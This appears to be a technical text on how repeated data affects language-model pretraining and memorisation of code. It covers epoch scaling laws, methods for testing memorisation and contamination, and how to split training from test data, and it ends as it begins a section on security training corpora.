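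If a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter by making four passes over its whole dataset, the dataset contains five unique tokens per parameter. If a tenth of its training instead consists of a small subset repeated 100 times, that subset contains only one unique token for every 50 parameters. The model has ample capacity to memorise so little text and trains on it often enough to do so.

### Why a moderate number of repeats can do the most damage

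Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) revisited the 2022 experiment with more recent methods in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web pages, kept repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens, and varied only the number of repeats. For the largest model, which trained on 6.9 billion tokens, that 10% could be 69 million tokens seen ten times or 690,000 tokens seen a thousand times.

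Loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. The largest model did worst when trained on about 4.5 million tokens repeated some 155 times each, and the smallest when trained on about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times. Larger models were therefore most vulnerable to fewer repeats of a larger set.

At the worst point, loss was usually only about 3% higher than without repetition. But loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a small increase cancels the benefit of a lot of compute. The 344-million-parameter model ended with the same loss as a repetition-free run that used 67% of the compute. If the repeated tokens had only been useless, it should have matched one that used about 90%. The repeats therefore also made the model learn less from the rest of its data, or undid some of what it had learned.

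The researchers ran each setting only once, and the conversion into compute rests on six runs, so the 67% is a rough estimate. They are more confident in the peak at a moderate number of repeats.

To explain the peak, they use linear regression, which predicts a value as a weighted sum of features. In their example, the model is given only some of the features that determine the answer. In any limited set of examples, the hidden features happen to vary along with some of the visible ones, so the model wrongly assigns their effect to the visible ones. These coincidences partly cancel out across many different examples, but copies of one example all contain the same coincidence, so its effect builds up.

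The expected error from such coincidences is proportional to

tr[(C₁ + rC₂)⁻¹ (C₁ + r²C₂) (C₁ + rC₂)⁻¹]

r is the number of copies, the matrix C₁ summarises the visible features of the unique examples, C₂ does the same for the repeated examples, and tr adds up the error in all directions. The r² reflects accumulated coincidences, and the two factors with a plain r reflect the extra weight of the copied examples.

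Suppose the learner sees 100 features and has 10,000 rows of data, of which 1,000 are repeated examples. Compared with 10,000 different rows, the formula gives approximately these errors:

| Repeated examples | Copies of each | Error relative to no repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 100 | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.9 times |

A single example can distort the learner's weights in only one of a hundred directions, however often it is repeated. A hundred examples can distort them in all hundred directions, but have little influence with only ten copies each. Ten examples with a hundred copies each do the most damage because they have considerable influence and distort the weights in several directions.

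Simulations of this model also reproduced the shift towards larger repeated sets as the learner's capacity grew. The pattern can therefore arise without any special property of neural networks, but it may have a different cause in language models. Hernandez and colleagues had linked the harm to damage in induction heads, parts of a network that continue patterns from earlier in the text.

Many files in public code have hundreds of copies, so removing heavily duplicated files matters more than avoiding a second pass over a clean corpus.

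### What another epoch costs

A developer with a fixed corpus needs to know whether another epoch will improve the model. When deciding whether to collect more data, it also helps to know how much better fresh data would be. Chai and Xiong measured both in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026). They report loss in bits per byte of text, which does not depend on how a tokeniser divides the text.

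A model with about 250 million parameters reached a loss of 1.084 bits per byte after one epoch over a billion tokens of web text. Four epochs over the same text lowered the loss to 1.007, and one epoch over four billion different tokens lowered it to 0.996. Repeating the text thus gave most of the benefit of fresh data.

To find a general rule, they trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs. The cost relative to the same amount of fresh data depended almost entirely on one quantity:

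z = (R − 1) × N/U

excess loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte

N here includes the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Because the exponent is close to 1, the penalty roughly doubles if the model trains for twice as many extra epochs or has half as much unique data.

They also measured how much fresh data each run was worth. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens, so a second pass is almost free. The value then falls, and Chai and Xiong define a critical epoch count at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average:

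critical epochs ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

The token count D includes repeated tokens, and the parameter count N excludes embeddings this time. The measured values were four to five epochs at up to 20 training tokens per parameter and about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Model size hardly affected these values.

A separate set of runs used the same billion tokens of web text for every model. The table shows the change in loss compared with a single epoch, so negative numbers are improvements.

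| Parameters | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 16 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 million | −0.041 | −0.068 | −0.083 | −0.090 | −0.094 |
| 252 million | −0.048 | −0.077 | −0.085 | −0.076 | −0.056 |
| 1 billion | −0.063 | −0.091 | −0.068 | +0.019 | +0.191 |
| 2 billion | −0.065 | −0.090 | −0.045 | +0.120 | +0.496 |

The smallest of these models was still improving slightly after 32 epochs, while the largest did best at about 3.6 and performed much worse after 16 epochs than after one. But when unique data grew in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs for web text stayed near four at every size. A larger model tolerates fewer epochs mainly because it has less unique data per parameter. A larger model trained on the same specialised corpus will therefore probably need fewer epochs.

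### Code tolerates fewer epochs than prose

Chai and Xiong also trained models of seven sizes, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on GitHub code, giving each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. They ran the same test on web text.

| Training data | Best number of epochs | Loss after 12 epochs compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 3.7–4.4 | 0.014–0.043 lower |
| GitHub code | 2.5–3.1 | 0.16–0.25 higher |

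Training for twelve epochs on code left every model worse than if it had stopped after the first, although twelve epochs on web text were still better than one. This is consistent with a comparison of seven kinds of text, in which the loss of a 59-million-parameter model rose more sharply after its minimum when individual tokens were more predictable. GitHub code was the most predictable of the seven, and after 16 epochs its loss was 0.16 above the minimum, while the loss for books had not risen.

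The harm from repetition appears only after the first few passes. When the same small model was trained on a billion unique tokens, about 17 per parameter, a second epoch gave 98 to 101% of the gain from fresh data on all five kinds of text tested, including GitHub code.

Code therefore needs more data than prose and can be repeated fewer times in training. Both differences could arise because much of a code corpus is predictable. Each pass would then contain less to learn, and a model would run out of general patterns sooner and start to memorise details. Code that repeats the same meaning in different wording, which these studies did not count, may add to the effect.

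### Where the scaling laws disagree

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla law. The simplest version is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(RU)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens the same as new ones. The last term adds a penalty for overfitting, which means learning details of the training text that do not apply elsewhere. This penalty equals P times z, so this law and Chai and Xiong's use the same key quantity.

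*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) instead extends the idea of effective tokens. It keeps the 2023 formula but lets R\* shrink as the model grows and as unique tokens per parameter increase. Under this law, extra epochs gradually stop helping but never make a model worse. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, 80 runs with repeated data could be compared with a model that saw the same data once, and 21 of them ended with a higher loss than that model. A formula based only on effective tokens cannot describe those 21 runs.

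The studies also disagree about what happens when training uses more tokens per parameter. Qin and colleagues conclude that repeats then lose value, whereas Chai and Xiong find that they hold their value better. Their different methods may partly explain this. Qin and colleagues calculate the value of repeats from a fitted formula, and where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in loss becomes a large error in effective tokens. Chai and Xiong read the value from measured runs, and when they tried calculating it indirectly from their own data, the trend disappeared. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), a mathematical analysis of linear regression, also lends some support to Chai and Xiong's finding.

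The studies also differ in their use of weight decay, which discourages memorisation by shrinking the parameters slightly at every step. Qin and colleagues tuned it and tried very strong settings, while Chai and Xiong used none. Their direct measurements seem more convincing, but may exaggerate the harm of repetition for a developer who uses weight decay.

Researchers also disagree about how to spend extra compute on a fixed corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models and more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs once compute is plentiful. Lovelace and colleagues tested their advice with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The older formula gave a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, and theirs gave one with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7,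 compared with 19.3 for the smaller one. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely choices, so lower is better.

They trace the older advice to a base formula fitted to another team's runs. After they refitted the formula to Muennighoff and colleagues' own data, the two analyses agreed.

Chai and Xiong recommend increasing model size and epochs together until loss stops improving, near the critical epoch count. This does not necessarily contradict Lovelace and colleagues, because their 2.2-billion-parameter model trained on only 0.7 tokens per parameter, and Chai and Xiong's recommendation covers 5 to 300. However, a very large model costs more to run, and none of these calculations includes that cost.

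### A worked repetition budget

Suppose a developer trains a model with 0.3 billion parameters on 1.5 billion unique tokens, or five per parameter. For four epochs, z = 3 × 0.3/1.5 = 0.6, and the excess loss is 0.0203 × 0.6^1.07, or about 0.012 bits per byte. The last column uses the law from Qin and colleagues, which gives an R\* of about 9.5 for this model.

| Epochs | z | Excess loss, Chai and Xiong | Worth in epochs of fresh data, Qin and colleagues |
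|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.020 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.029 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 0.066 | 8.5 |

Both laws predict little penalty from repeating data for four epochs, but they lead to different decisions at 16. Under the effective-token law, 16 epochs are still worth more than eight epochs of fresh data, so a developer with spare compute would continue.

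The critical epoch count suggests stopping much earlier, at about six epochs. The count depends on D, which depends on the number of epochs, so the formula has to return the same number of epochs that was used to calculate D. Six epochs give 30 training tokens per parameter, and the formula then returns 2.7 × 30^0.24, or 6.1. For this amount of unique data, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves also reach their lowest loss at about six epochs, with a model of 361 million parameters, the largest in that set of runs.

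The limit would probably be lower for code. In the GitHub comparison, models of about this size did best on code after roughly 60% as many epochs as on web text. If the same proportion held at five unique tokens per parameter, which nobody appears to have measured, the limit would be about four epochs.

The constants 0.0203, 1.07, 2.7 and 0.24 come from models with fewer than 0.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on web text. They give absurd results when applied far outside these conditions. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on a fuzzing corpus of 50 million tokens, they give z = 420 and an excess loss of 13 bits per byte, although a byte contains only eight bits.

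Qin and colleagues also extrapolate from models of at most 0.6 billion parameters. They advise about four epochs for a model with around 3 billion parameters and 20 unique tokens per parameter, and fewer for larger models or larger corpora.

Most specialists will continue training an existing model, which none of these laws covers. Such a model has already learned how code works in general, so it has less to gain from the new corpus, but it may also need fewer tokens to learn what is new. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repetition can help when fine-tuning on long written-out reasoning, where several epochs over a small set can work better than one epoch over a larger set with the same number of training steps. That finding concerns worked answers to requests and may not apply to next-token training on source files.

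A short trial is safer than any of the formulas. The developer can hold out some projects, train with two, four and eight epochs, and compare the losses. Each trial needs its own complete learning-rate schedule. In one of Chai and Xiong's comparisons, the ranking of two ways of repeating data reversed in the last tenth of training, so a developer judging by a checkpoint from the middle of a long run would have chosen the wrong one. Loss on held-out code is a reasonable first measure. Qin and colleagues found that it predicted results on other tests equally well with and without repetition, though only for small models.

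### Reducing the harm from repetition

The spacing of repeated data can greatly affect the loss. Chai and Xiong split a billion tokens into portions and compared normal epochs with runs that repeated each portion several times before moving to the next. Every model saw the same text equally often, but immediate repetition raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Reordering the portions within normal epochs changed the loss by less than 0.01.

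Version histories create a similar risk if the software places all the versions of a file as separate documents next to each other. The experiment used exact repeats, so near-identical versions may do less harm, but shuffling them takes almost no effort.

Spreading repeats over many files also helps. Chai and Xiong compared two ways of replacing a quarter of the fresh tokens with repeats. Drawing half of the training tokens from a set seen twice gave a loss 0.004 bits per byte lower than drawing a third from a set seen four times. The difference was small, but it had the same direction in all 18 paired comparisons.

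Loss rises more when training repeats a smaller set of code more times. At 20 training tokens per parameter, loss rose by 0.027 to 0.034 bits per byte when half of the training data was GitHub code seen eight times, but by at most 0.004 when the code was seen twice. A developer who wants to give good files extra weight is therefore better off repeating many of them twice than a few of them eight times.

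Stronger regularisation (methods that discourage memorisation) allows more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from the standard 0.1 to 1.0, which reduced their overfitting coefficient P by about 70%. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, the best predicted plan under standard weight decay was 3 billion parameters and two epochs, which gave a perplexity of 23.1. Under strong weight decay, it was 1 billion parameters and six epochs, which gave a lower, and so better, perplexity of 20.3. But strong weight decay made models worse when they saw their data only once, so it is worth using only when repetition is heavy.

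Another method is to divide repeated text into different tokens each time, for example by sometimes splitting a long token into shorter ones. Chai and Xiong found that this raised the loss by 0.010 bits per byte at four epochs, but lowered it by 0.022 at eight and by 0.154 at 16. They tested it only on web text. The method also produces more tokens to train on, which adds computation.

Developers can also replace some repeats with rewritten text. Qin and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to paraphrase web pages in other formats, such as questions and tables. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, training on paraphrases worked better than training on repeats for models below about 50 million parameters, and worse for models above about 190 million. Paraphrases written by a more capable model might still work better than repeats for larger models.

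Another option is to add real code in a second programming language. Yang and colleagues compared training for two epochs on 64 billion tokens of one language with training for one epoch on those tokens plus 64 billion tokens of a second language. For JavaScript, adding TypeScript lowered the loss from 0.542 to 0.517. Six of the seven languages benefited from every added language, but Python did slightly worse with each one except Java.

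The largest gain, 20.5% for Java when combined with C#, is hard to believe, because the Chinchilla law that Luo and colleagues fitted to code predicts that doubling 64 billion tokens of fresh data would improve results by only about 3%. The Java model trained on repeated data may have been unusually poor.

Adding prose looks less promising. Luo and colleagues repeated their 117 runs with 30% prose and again with 70%. At 0.94 billion parameters, pure code gave the lowest loss on code at every ratio of code tokens to parameters. Because this ratio counted only code tokens, the model with 30% prose did worse than the pure-code model despite training on 43% more tokens in total.

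They also report that prose helps much smaller models when code is scarce, but the clearest example, a model with 32 million parameters, is extrapolated from the fitted formula. The smallest model they trained has 0.2 billion. These runs also did not compare adding prose with training for another epoch on the same code, which is the choice a developer with a small corpus has to make.

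## Testing whether a model has memorised its training code

Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts new code on average, but it does not show which training files the model can reproduce. A model can predict new code well and still return a function from its training data word for word when a prompt resembles the original file.

### How repetition leads to copying

Each time a passage occurs in training, its tokens become a little more probable. The probability that the model writes the whole passage is the product of the token probabilities:

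P(passage | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × …

If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9, the model writes the full passage about once in 200 attempts. At 0.99 per token it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 0.999, 95%. A few extra repetitions in the training data can therefore make a passage that almost never appears in the output appear routinely. Most of the tests below use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token, so it reproduces the full passage if the right token ranks first at every step.

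Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, measured the effect on English web pages. They found a 61-word sentence about wedding ideas that occurred 61,036 times in C4, although C4's makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. They found such passages with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Sorting puts copies of a passage next to each other, even when the documents around them differ. The same method would find a function pasted into an otherwise different source file.

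The team trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4 and generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. The table shows the share of the output that was part of a run of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Without near-duplicate pages | 0.189% | 0.264% |
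| Without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Near-duplicates made up only 3% of the pages, yet removing them cut copying tenfold after one epoch, so most of the copied text must have come from a small, heavily repeated part of the corpus. A second epoch increased copying in both models trained on deduplicated data, but it remained far below that of the model trained on the original data.

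### Prompting with the start of a training file

The simplest test for memorisation is to give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and compare its output with the rest. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi applied this test to StarCoder2, whose training data is public, in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025). They cut 300-token passages from random positions in the Java files of The Stack v2 and kept only those with more than three duplicates in the corpus. For 1,000 of these passages, they checked whether the model reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly.

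When prompted with the 250 preceding tokens, the 15-billion-parameter model reproduced 54.9% of the passages. With 100 tokens, it reproduced 45.5%, and the 3-billion-parameter model reproduced 38.9%. Every passage had several copies, so these figures don't show how often the model would reproduce a file that occurs only once.

Two of the researchers also sorted the passages by hand and agreed on the category of 899. They repeated the test after fine-tuning the model to complete lines of Java.

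| Kind of passage | Number | Copied by the 15-billion-parameter model | Copied after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries and other data | 164 | 81% | 29% |
| Licence text | 124 | 76% | 12% |
| Ordinary code | 388 | 35% | 16% |
| Documentation | 173 | 30% | 9% |
| Test code | 50 | 8% | 8% |

Salerno and colleagues did not test why the model copied data and licences so much more often than ordinary code. The number of copies is a likely reason, because "more than three duplicates" covers both a function with five copies and a licence with many thousands. People also copy licences word for word for legal reasons. Ordinary code varies more, and the test counts even one different variable name as a failure. Some data may follow a visible pattern, such as a list of consecutive character codes, that a model can continue without having memorised the data. Comparing passages with the same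 number of copies in each category would show how much the kind of text itself matters.

The model may still have the text memorised despite the drop after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes what a model tends to write, and a different prompt might still make it reproduce the passage.

### Comparison with a model that never saw the file

A model can sometimes complete a passage it has never seen. Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2 on 20,000 Java files from The Heap, a 2025 collection made for testing code models. The Heap contains code under strong copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same licence. StarCoder2's developers had excluded such code from training, and The Heap's makers had removed near-duplicates of files in The Stack. Before fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model still exactly completed 120 of 917 passages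 from these files. Of those 120, 107 were licence text, which is the same in many unrelated files.

The results for the largest model show why this baseline matters. The prompts here had 100 tokens, and fine-tuning lasted three epochs.

| Copies of the passage in the fine-tuning data | Completed before fine-tuning | Completed after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 35.2% |
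| 3 | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 30.0% | 60.9% |

After fine-tuning, the model scored highest on passages with more than three copies, but it could complete 30% of them before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning added 31 percentage points for these passages and 42 for those with three copies. It added only five points for passages that occurred once, so three epochs over unique code caused little exact copying.

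The ideal test compares the model with a second one trained on the same data without the file, but a separate training run for every file would cost far too much. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, instead compare the file with similar text that the model cannot have seen. In one experiment, the open model OLMo 2 completed ten-token endings from Wikipedia pages in its training data 7.5% of the time, and endings from pages it had never seen about 1.8% of the time. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary predictability. Such predictability is a particular problem when testing short files and one-line fixes.

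To judge a single file, they calculate the probability that the model would generate it and rank it among N comparable unseen files:

p = (1 + number of unseen files that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

Suppose a tester compares a suspect fuzz harness with 999 unseen ones, and four of them score at least as high. Then p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. With a threshold of 0.01, the tester would classify the suspect as memorised. This threshold would misclassify an unseen harness at most about 1% of the time, so testing 1,000 such harnesses could produce around ten false alarms.

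The unseen files must match the file being tested in source, format and length, and a small field may not have enough of them. With 49 unseen harnesses, the p-value cannot fall below 0.02. A file whose score does not exceed the limit may still be memorised, since another prompt might have produced a higher score.

### Small changes to the prompt

Many developers don't publish their training data, so a tester may not know which files a model was trained on. The tester can instead change the prompt slightly and measure how much the answers get worse. If a model relies on a memorised example, a small change may stop it from finding the answer, whereas a model that can work out the solution should still find it.

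In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) applied this test to eight open code models and 19 benchmarks. They reworded written tasks and gave variables random names in tasks that supplied code, increasing the changes over five levels. A model's sensitivity is its largest drop in performance from one level to the next. For example, a model with average scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 would have a sensitivity of 0.5.

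| Task | Typical sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Describing code | Below 0.3 |
| Writing code from a description | Mostly below 0.4 |
| Writing tests | 0.4–0.7 |
| Repairing bugs in Defects4J | 0.2–0.4 |
| Repairing bugs in the other collections | 0.5–0.8 |
| Finding vulnerabilities in CVEFixes | Below 0.1 |
| Finding vulnerabilities in the other collections | 0.4–0.8 |

The low values for Defects4J and CVEFixes were unexpected, because many researchers suspect that models have seen both. Defects4J contains 854 bugs from real Java projects, and CVEFixes contains fixes for publicly known vulnerabilities. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the general patterns behind these bugs.

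However, low sensitivity does not show that a benchmark was absent from the training data. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found a large overlap between Defects4J and The Stack. Djiré and colleagues themselves point out that heavy duplication might teach a model to tolerate small changes around a memorised example. Public code contains many renamed copies, so a model may have learned to ignore changes to variable names. A model that performs badly from the start also has little room to get worse, which could explain low sensitivity on some vulnerability tests.

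High sensitivity is also ambiguous, because random variable names make a function harder to understand even for someone who has never seen the original. The clearest warning sign in the study was StarCoder's sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems. StarCoder's developers had included APPS in its training data, which is independent evidence of exposure.

### Running the output

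All the tests so far can miss a model that reproduces what a function does in different wording. Meeus and colleagues looked for this in June 2026. They count a function as functionally memorised if it meets three conditions:

1. The model's version gives the same results as the original on at least 80% of the test inputs.
2. The two versions have a BLEU score below 0.75. BLEU measures how many sequences of one to four tokens two texts share.
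3. A comparable model that did not train on the function fails to reach 80%.

The Type III clone of `total` illustrates the third condition. It rejects numbers above 1,000, but nothing in its first line, `int total(int n)`, suggests this limit. If only the model that had trained on the clone added the limit, memorisation would be a plausible explanation.

For OLMo 3, Meeus and colleagues compared the model at the end of pre-training with the same model after mid-training, using Python, Java, C, Rust and Go functions from the mid-training data. They also tested two older models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder, on Python functions from their training data. A language model first selected functions whose logic an owner might want to keep confidential, which were 7 to 10% of those it examined. The models being tested then received the first line of each selected function and up to 250 tokens of the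 code before it, without the function's description.

The AI coding agent then ran the original and both models' versions on inputs it had designed without looking at the models' code. Two results counted as a match only if all observable behaviour was the same, including calls to other software. In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The model that had trained on it wrote a differently structured function that matched the original on 80% of inputs, despite a BLEU score of only 0.26. The comparison model's version never matched the original.

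The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 had functionally memorised 1.0 to 3.4% of the selected functions, depending on the dataset, with the highest rates in C and Rust. The range was 0.7 to 2.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.3 to 0.5% for StarCoder and CrystalCoder. These rates apply to functions with distinctive logic and may differ for ordinary code.

In the larger OLMo 3, comparing text missed 92.2% of the cases that running the code detected. Of the functions that text comparison did flag, 66.9% did not behave like the original, often because the model had copied only a description or some standard lines. An audit for leaked code therefore needs both methods.

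Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison model is an imperfect control. Mid-training included much more than the functions under test and may have improved the model's general coding ability, so some of the matches could result from that ability rather than memorisation. Running the same test on similar functions absent from both models' training data would show how large this effect is.

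The same problem affects the earlier finding that functions whose behaviour the model reproduced without copying their wording had far more semantic duplicates than functions it did not reproduce. Python functions that the model copied nearly word for word had the most near-duplicates in wording, averaging 4.8, compared with 0.9 for those reproduced only in behaviour. When a statistical model included both kinds of duplicate, duplicates in wording mainly predicted copied text, and semantic duplicates predicted copied behaviour. The pattern held in all five languages.

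This association does not prove that semantic duplicates cause functional memorisation. A function that many people have written in their own way probably performs a common task, which a model could work out more easily. If mid-training improved the model's general skill, the model might improve most on common functions, and the same association would appear without memorisation. To establish the cause, researchers would have to add reworded versions of a random subset of functions to the training data and train a model on the result.

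### How duplicates inflate test scores

In 2018, Allamanis measured how much scores rise when the test data contains copies of training files. He scored a small language model trained on JavaScript on a test set with those copies, and again without them. Removing the copies lowered its accuracy in predicting the next token from 55.1% to 49.1%. Its accuracy on names, which are harder to predict, fell by about half, from 17.7% to 8.6%.

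The gap widened as he enlarged the model, so duplicates can also distort comparisons between models. He recommends running the same test on a program that just looks up the most similar training example. If that program performs nearly as well as the model, the test may mostly measure duplication.

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two public training sets for the solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. They first compared characters, then compared the structure of the 500 closest matches with a plagiarism detector that ignores names. In StarCoderData, the training data of the first StarCoder models, they found perfect matches for 18.9% of the HumanEval solutions and 20.8% of the MBPP solutions, even though its makers had already tried to remove both benchmarks by text search.

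Removing these problems lowered the largest StarCoderBase model's score from 30.5% to 22.6% on HumanEval and from 41.6% to 33.8% on MBPP. The drop might only mean that problems with published solutions are easier. To check this, Riddell and colleagues gave the same problems to CodeGen-NL, a model trained on another dataset, The Pile.

| Benchmark | Model | Solution in StarCoderData | Other problems |
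|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | StarCoderBase | 71.2% | 33.8% |
| MBPP | CodeGen-NL | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| HumanEval | StarCoderBase | 64.5% | 22.6% |
| HumanEval | CodeGen-NL | 48.4% | 6.8% |

On MBPP, CodeGen-NL did worse on the problems with solutions in StarCoderData, StarCoderBase's training set, than on the rest, so StarCoderBase's high score on them cannot be explained by the problems being easier. On HumanEval, both models did much better on the problems with solutions in StarCoderData. Of these 31 problems, 16 also had solutions in The Pile, which CodeGen-NL was trained on, so it may have memorised them too. The problems may also have been easier, and this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

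A model can fail a problem even when its training data contains similar solutions. StarCoderBase failed an MBPP problem whose solution is the single line `return (N - 1)`, although its training data contained at least ten similar programs. One possible reason is that such a short function contains nothing to link it to the question.

Riddell and colleagues could not retrain the models without the solutions, but Hernández López and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on smaller models. They studied copies shared between datasets, which arise because researchers often take both pre-training and test data from GitHub. Between 13% and 23% of the examples in three popular fine-tuning datasets had near-duplicates in CodeSearchNet, a common pre-training dataset.

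The experiment compared pairs of models, with each model pre-trained on about 129,000 functions. Both models in a pair were trained on the same 100,000 functions. The other 29,000 overlapped with the fine-tuning datasets for one model and were unrelated functions for the other. After identical fine-tuning, both models were tested on the overlapping test examples. The table shows how many points the model exposed to the overlap gained over the other, on scales from 0 to 100.

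| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Java to C# | 0.1 | 1.0 | 11.3 |
| Describing Python functions | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Describing Java methods | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Finding Python code from a description | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. LoRA and prefix tuning leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small number of additional ones, so they probably preserve more of what the model memorised in pre-training. The exposed model's advantage was statistically significant in all four tasks with LoRA and prefix tuning, but only in the last two with full fine-tuning.

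Because the team controlled the training data, this experiment shows that exposure caused the gains. Most of the gains were small, though, and the models trained for 20 epochs on a tiny dataset. A model trained on the same examples once, among billions of others, might gain less.

### Splitting by project and by date

Splitting code into training and test sets file by file puts parts of the same project in both. If a project has a file `read_png.c` and a near-copy `read_apng.c`, a random split that uses 80% of files for training has a 32% chance of putting one in each set. The model may then recall the training file when tested on the other. Files in the same project that are not copies also share names and coding conventions.

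Splitting a dataset by project keeps all of a project's files on the same side of the train-test split. In Java-Large, one of the collections Allamanis examined, this reduced the share of test files with copies in the training set from 24.1% to 8.9%. The remaining copies came from code shared between projects, so dataset builders still have to search for near-duplicates across the split. Forks belong on the same side as the original project.

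Splitting the data by project is not always the most realistic choice. A company may train a model on its own projects and use it to write new code for them. Allamanis notes that such a model will be used on new files from projects it was trained on, and a fair test can reproduce this as long as it contains no copies.

Splitting by date trains the model on older code and tests it on newer code, which resembles how people use a finished model. It is also the most practical option for a model with secret training data, if its developer states when the data ends. But a file's contents can be older than its upload date. Somebody can paste a ten-year-old function into a new project, and the latest version of an old file usually contains mostly old text. The builder therefore has to search the older code for the contents of each test file, as with the SWE-bench fixes that persist in later versions.

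A dataset like The Heap adds a third safeguard by collecting code under copyleft licences, which some model developers avoid. This works only for models whose developers did exclude copyleft code, since a model trained on all public code may have seen every file in the dataset.

### Separating useful knowledge from copied answers

Memorisation is sometimes useful. Programmers remember how to call common libraries and the usual way to open a file or check for an error. The Atheris harness in the section on filtering begins its last step with `atheris.Setup(sys.argv, test_one_input)`. A model can't derive the function's name or the order of its arguments from general principles, so it has to have memorised them or read them in the documentation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks require memorisation, and that they did not study the possible drawbacks of deduplication.

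Such knowledge helps with new tasks, while a memorised answer helps only when the same task comes up again. Someone who controls the training data can measure the two separately. The builder writes several hundred tasks with working answers, selects half of them at random, and adds only those answers to the training data. The other answers, and any near-copies of them, stay out. A further set of tasks uses a library that the model has never seen, with the documentation in the prompt. The builder then runs the model's code to see whether it works. Suppose these are the results:

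| Library | Answer | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data | In the training data | 80% |
| In the training data | Withheld | 58% |
| Unseen, with documentation | Withheld | 35% |

The answers the model saw were chosen at random, so the 22-point difference between the first two rows measures how much it gained from seeing them. With 200 tasks in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about nine points. The 58% is the best estimate of how the model will do on new tasks with this library. The further drop to 35% suggests that familiarity with the library helps a good deal, although the tasks in the last row might also be harder.

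A tester who cannot randomise a model's training data can follow Riddell and colleagues and give the same tasks to a model trained on other data, to check whether the published tasks are easier in themselves. The tester can also change each task so that the published answer no longer works, for example by asking for a version of `total` that leaves out multiples of three, or for a harness that calls a different function of the same library. A model that has learned how to use the library can adapt its answer, while one that depends on a memorised answer will tend to repeat the original. The tester should also give the changed tasks to a comparison model, because a change can make a task harder as well as less familiar.

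## Building a training corpus for software security

A model for security work can learn from writing about security, such as advisories, standards and tutorials, and from code with known flaws, ideally paired with the corrected version. The writing is plentiful but contains many duplicates, while code with known flaws is scarce and much of it is mislabeled.

### Why good data is scarce

Researchers have confirmed few flaws in real code. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested every function labelled vulnerable in three widely used collections and confirmed 15,890 distinct vulnerable functions. By comparison, OpenCoder's team had about 30 million Python files left after deduplication. Companies also keep many reports of flaws private, though nobody seems to have counted these reports. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025)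 lists the lack of clean public data among the main barriers to using language models in security.

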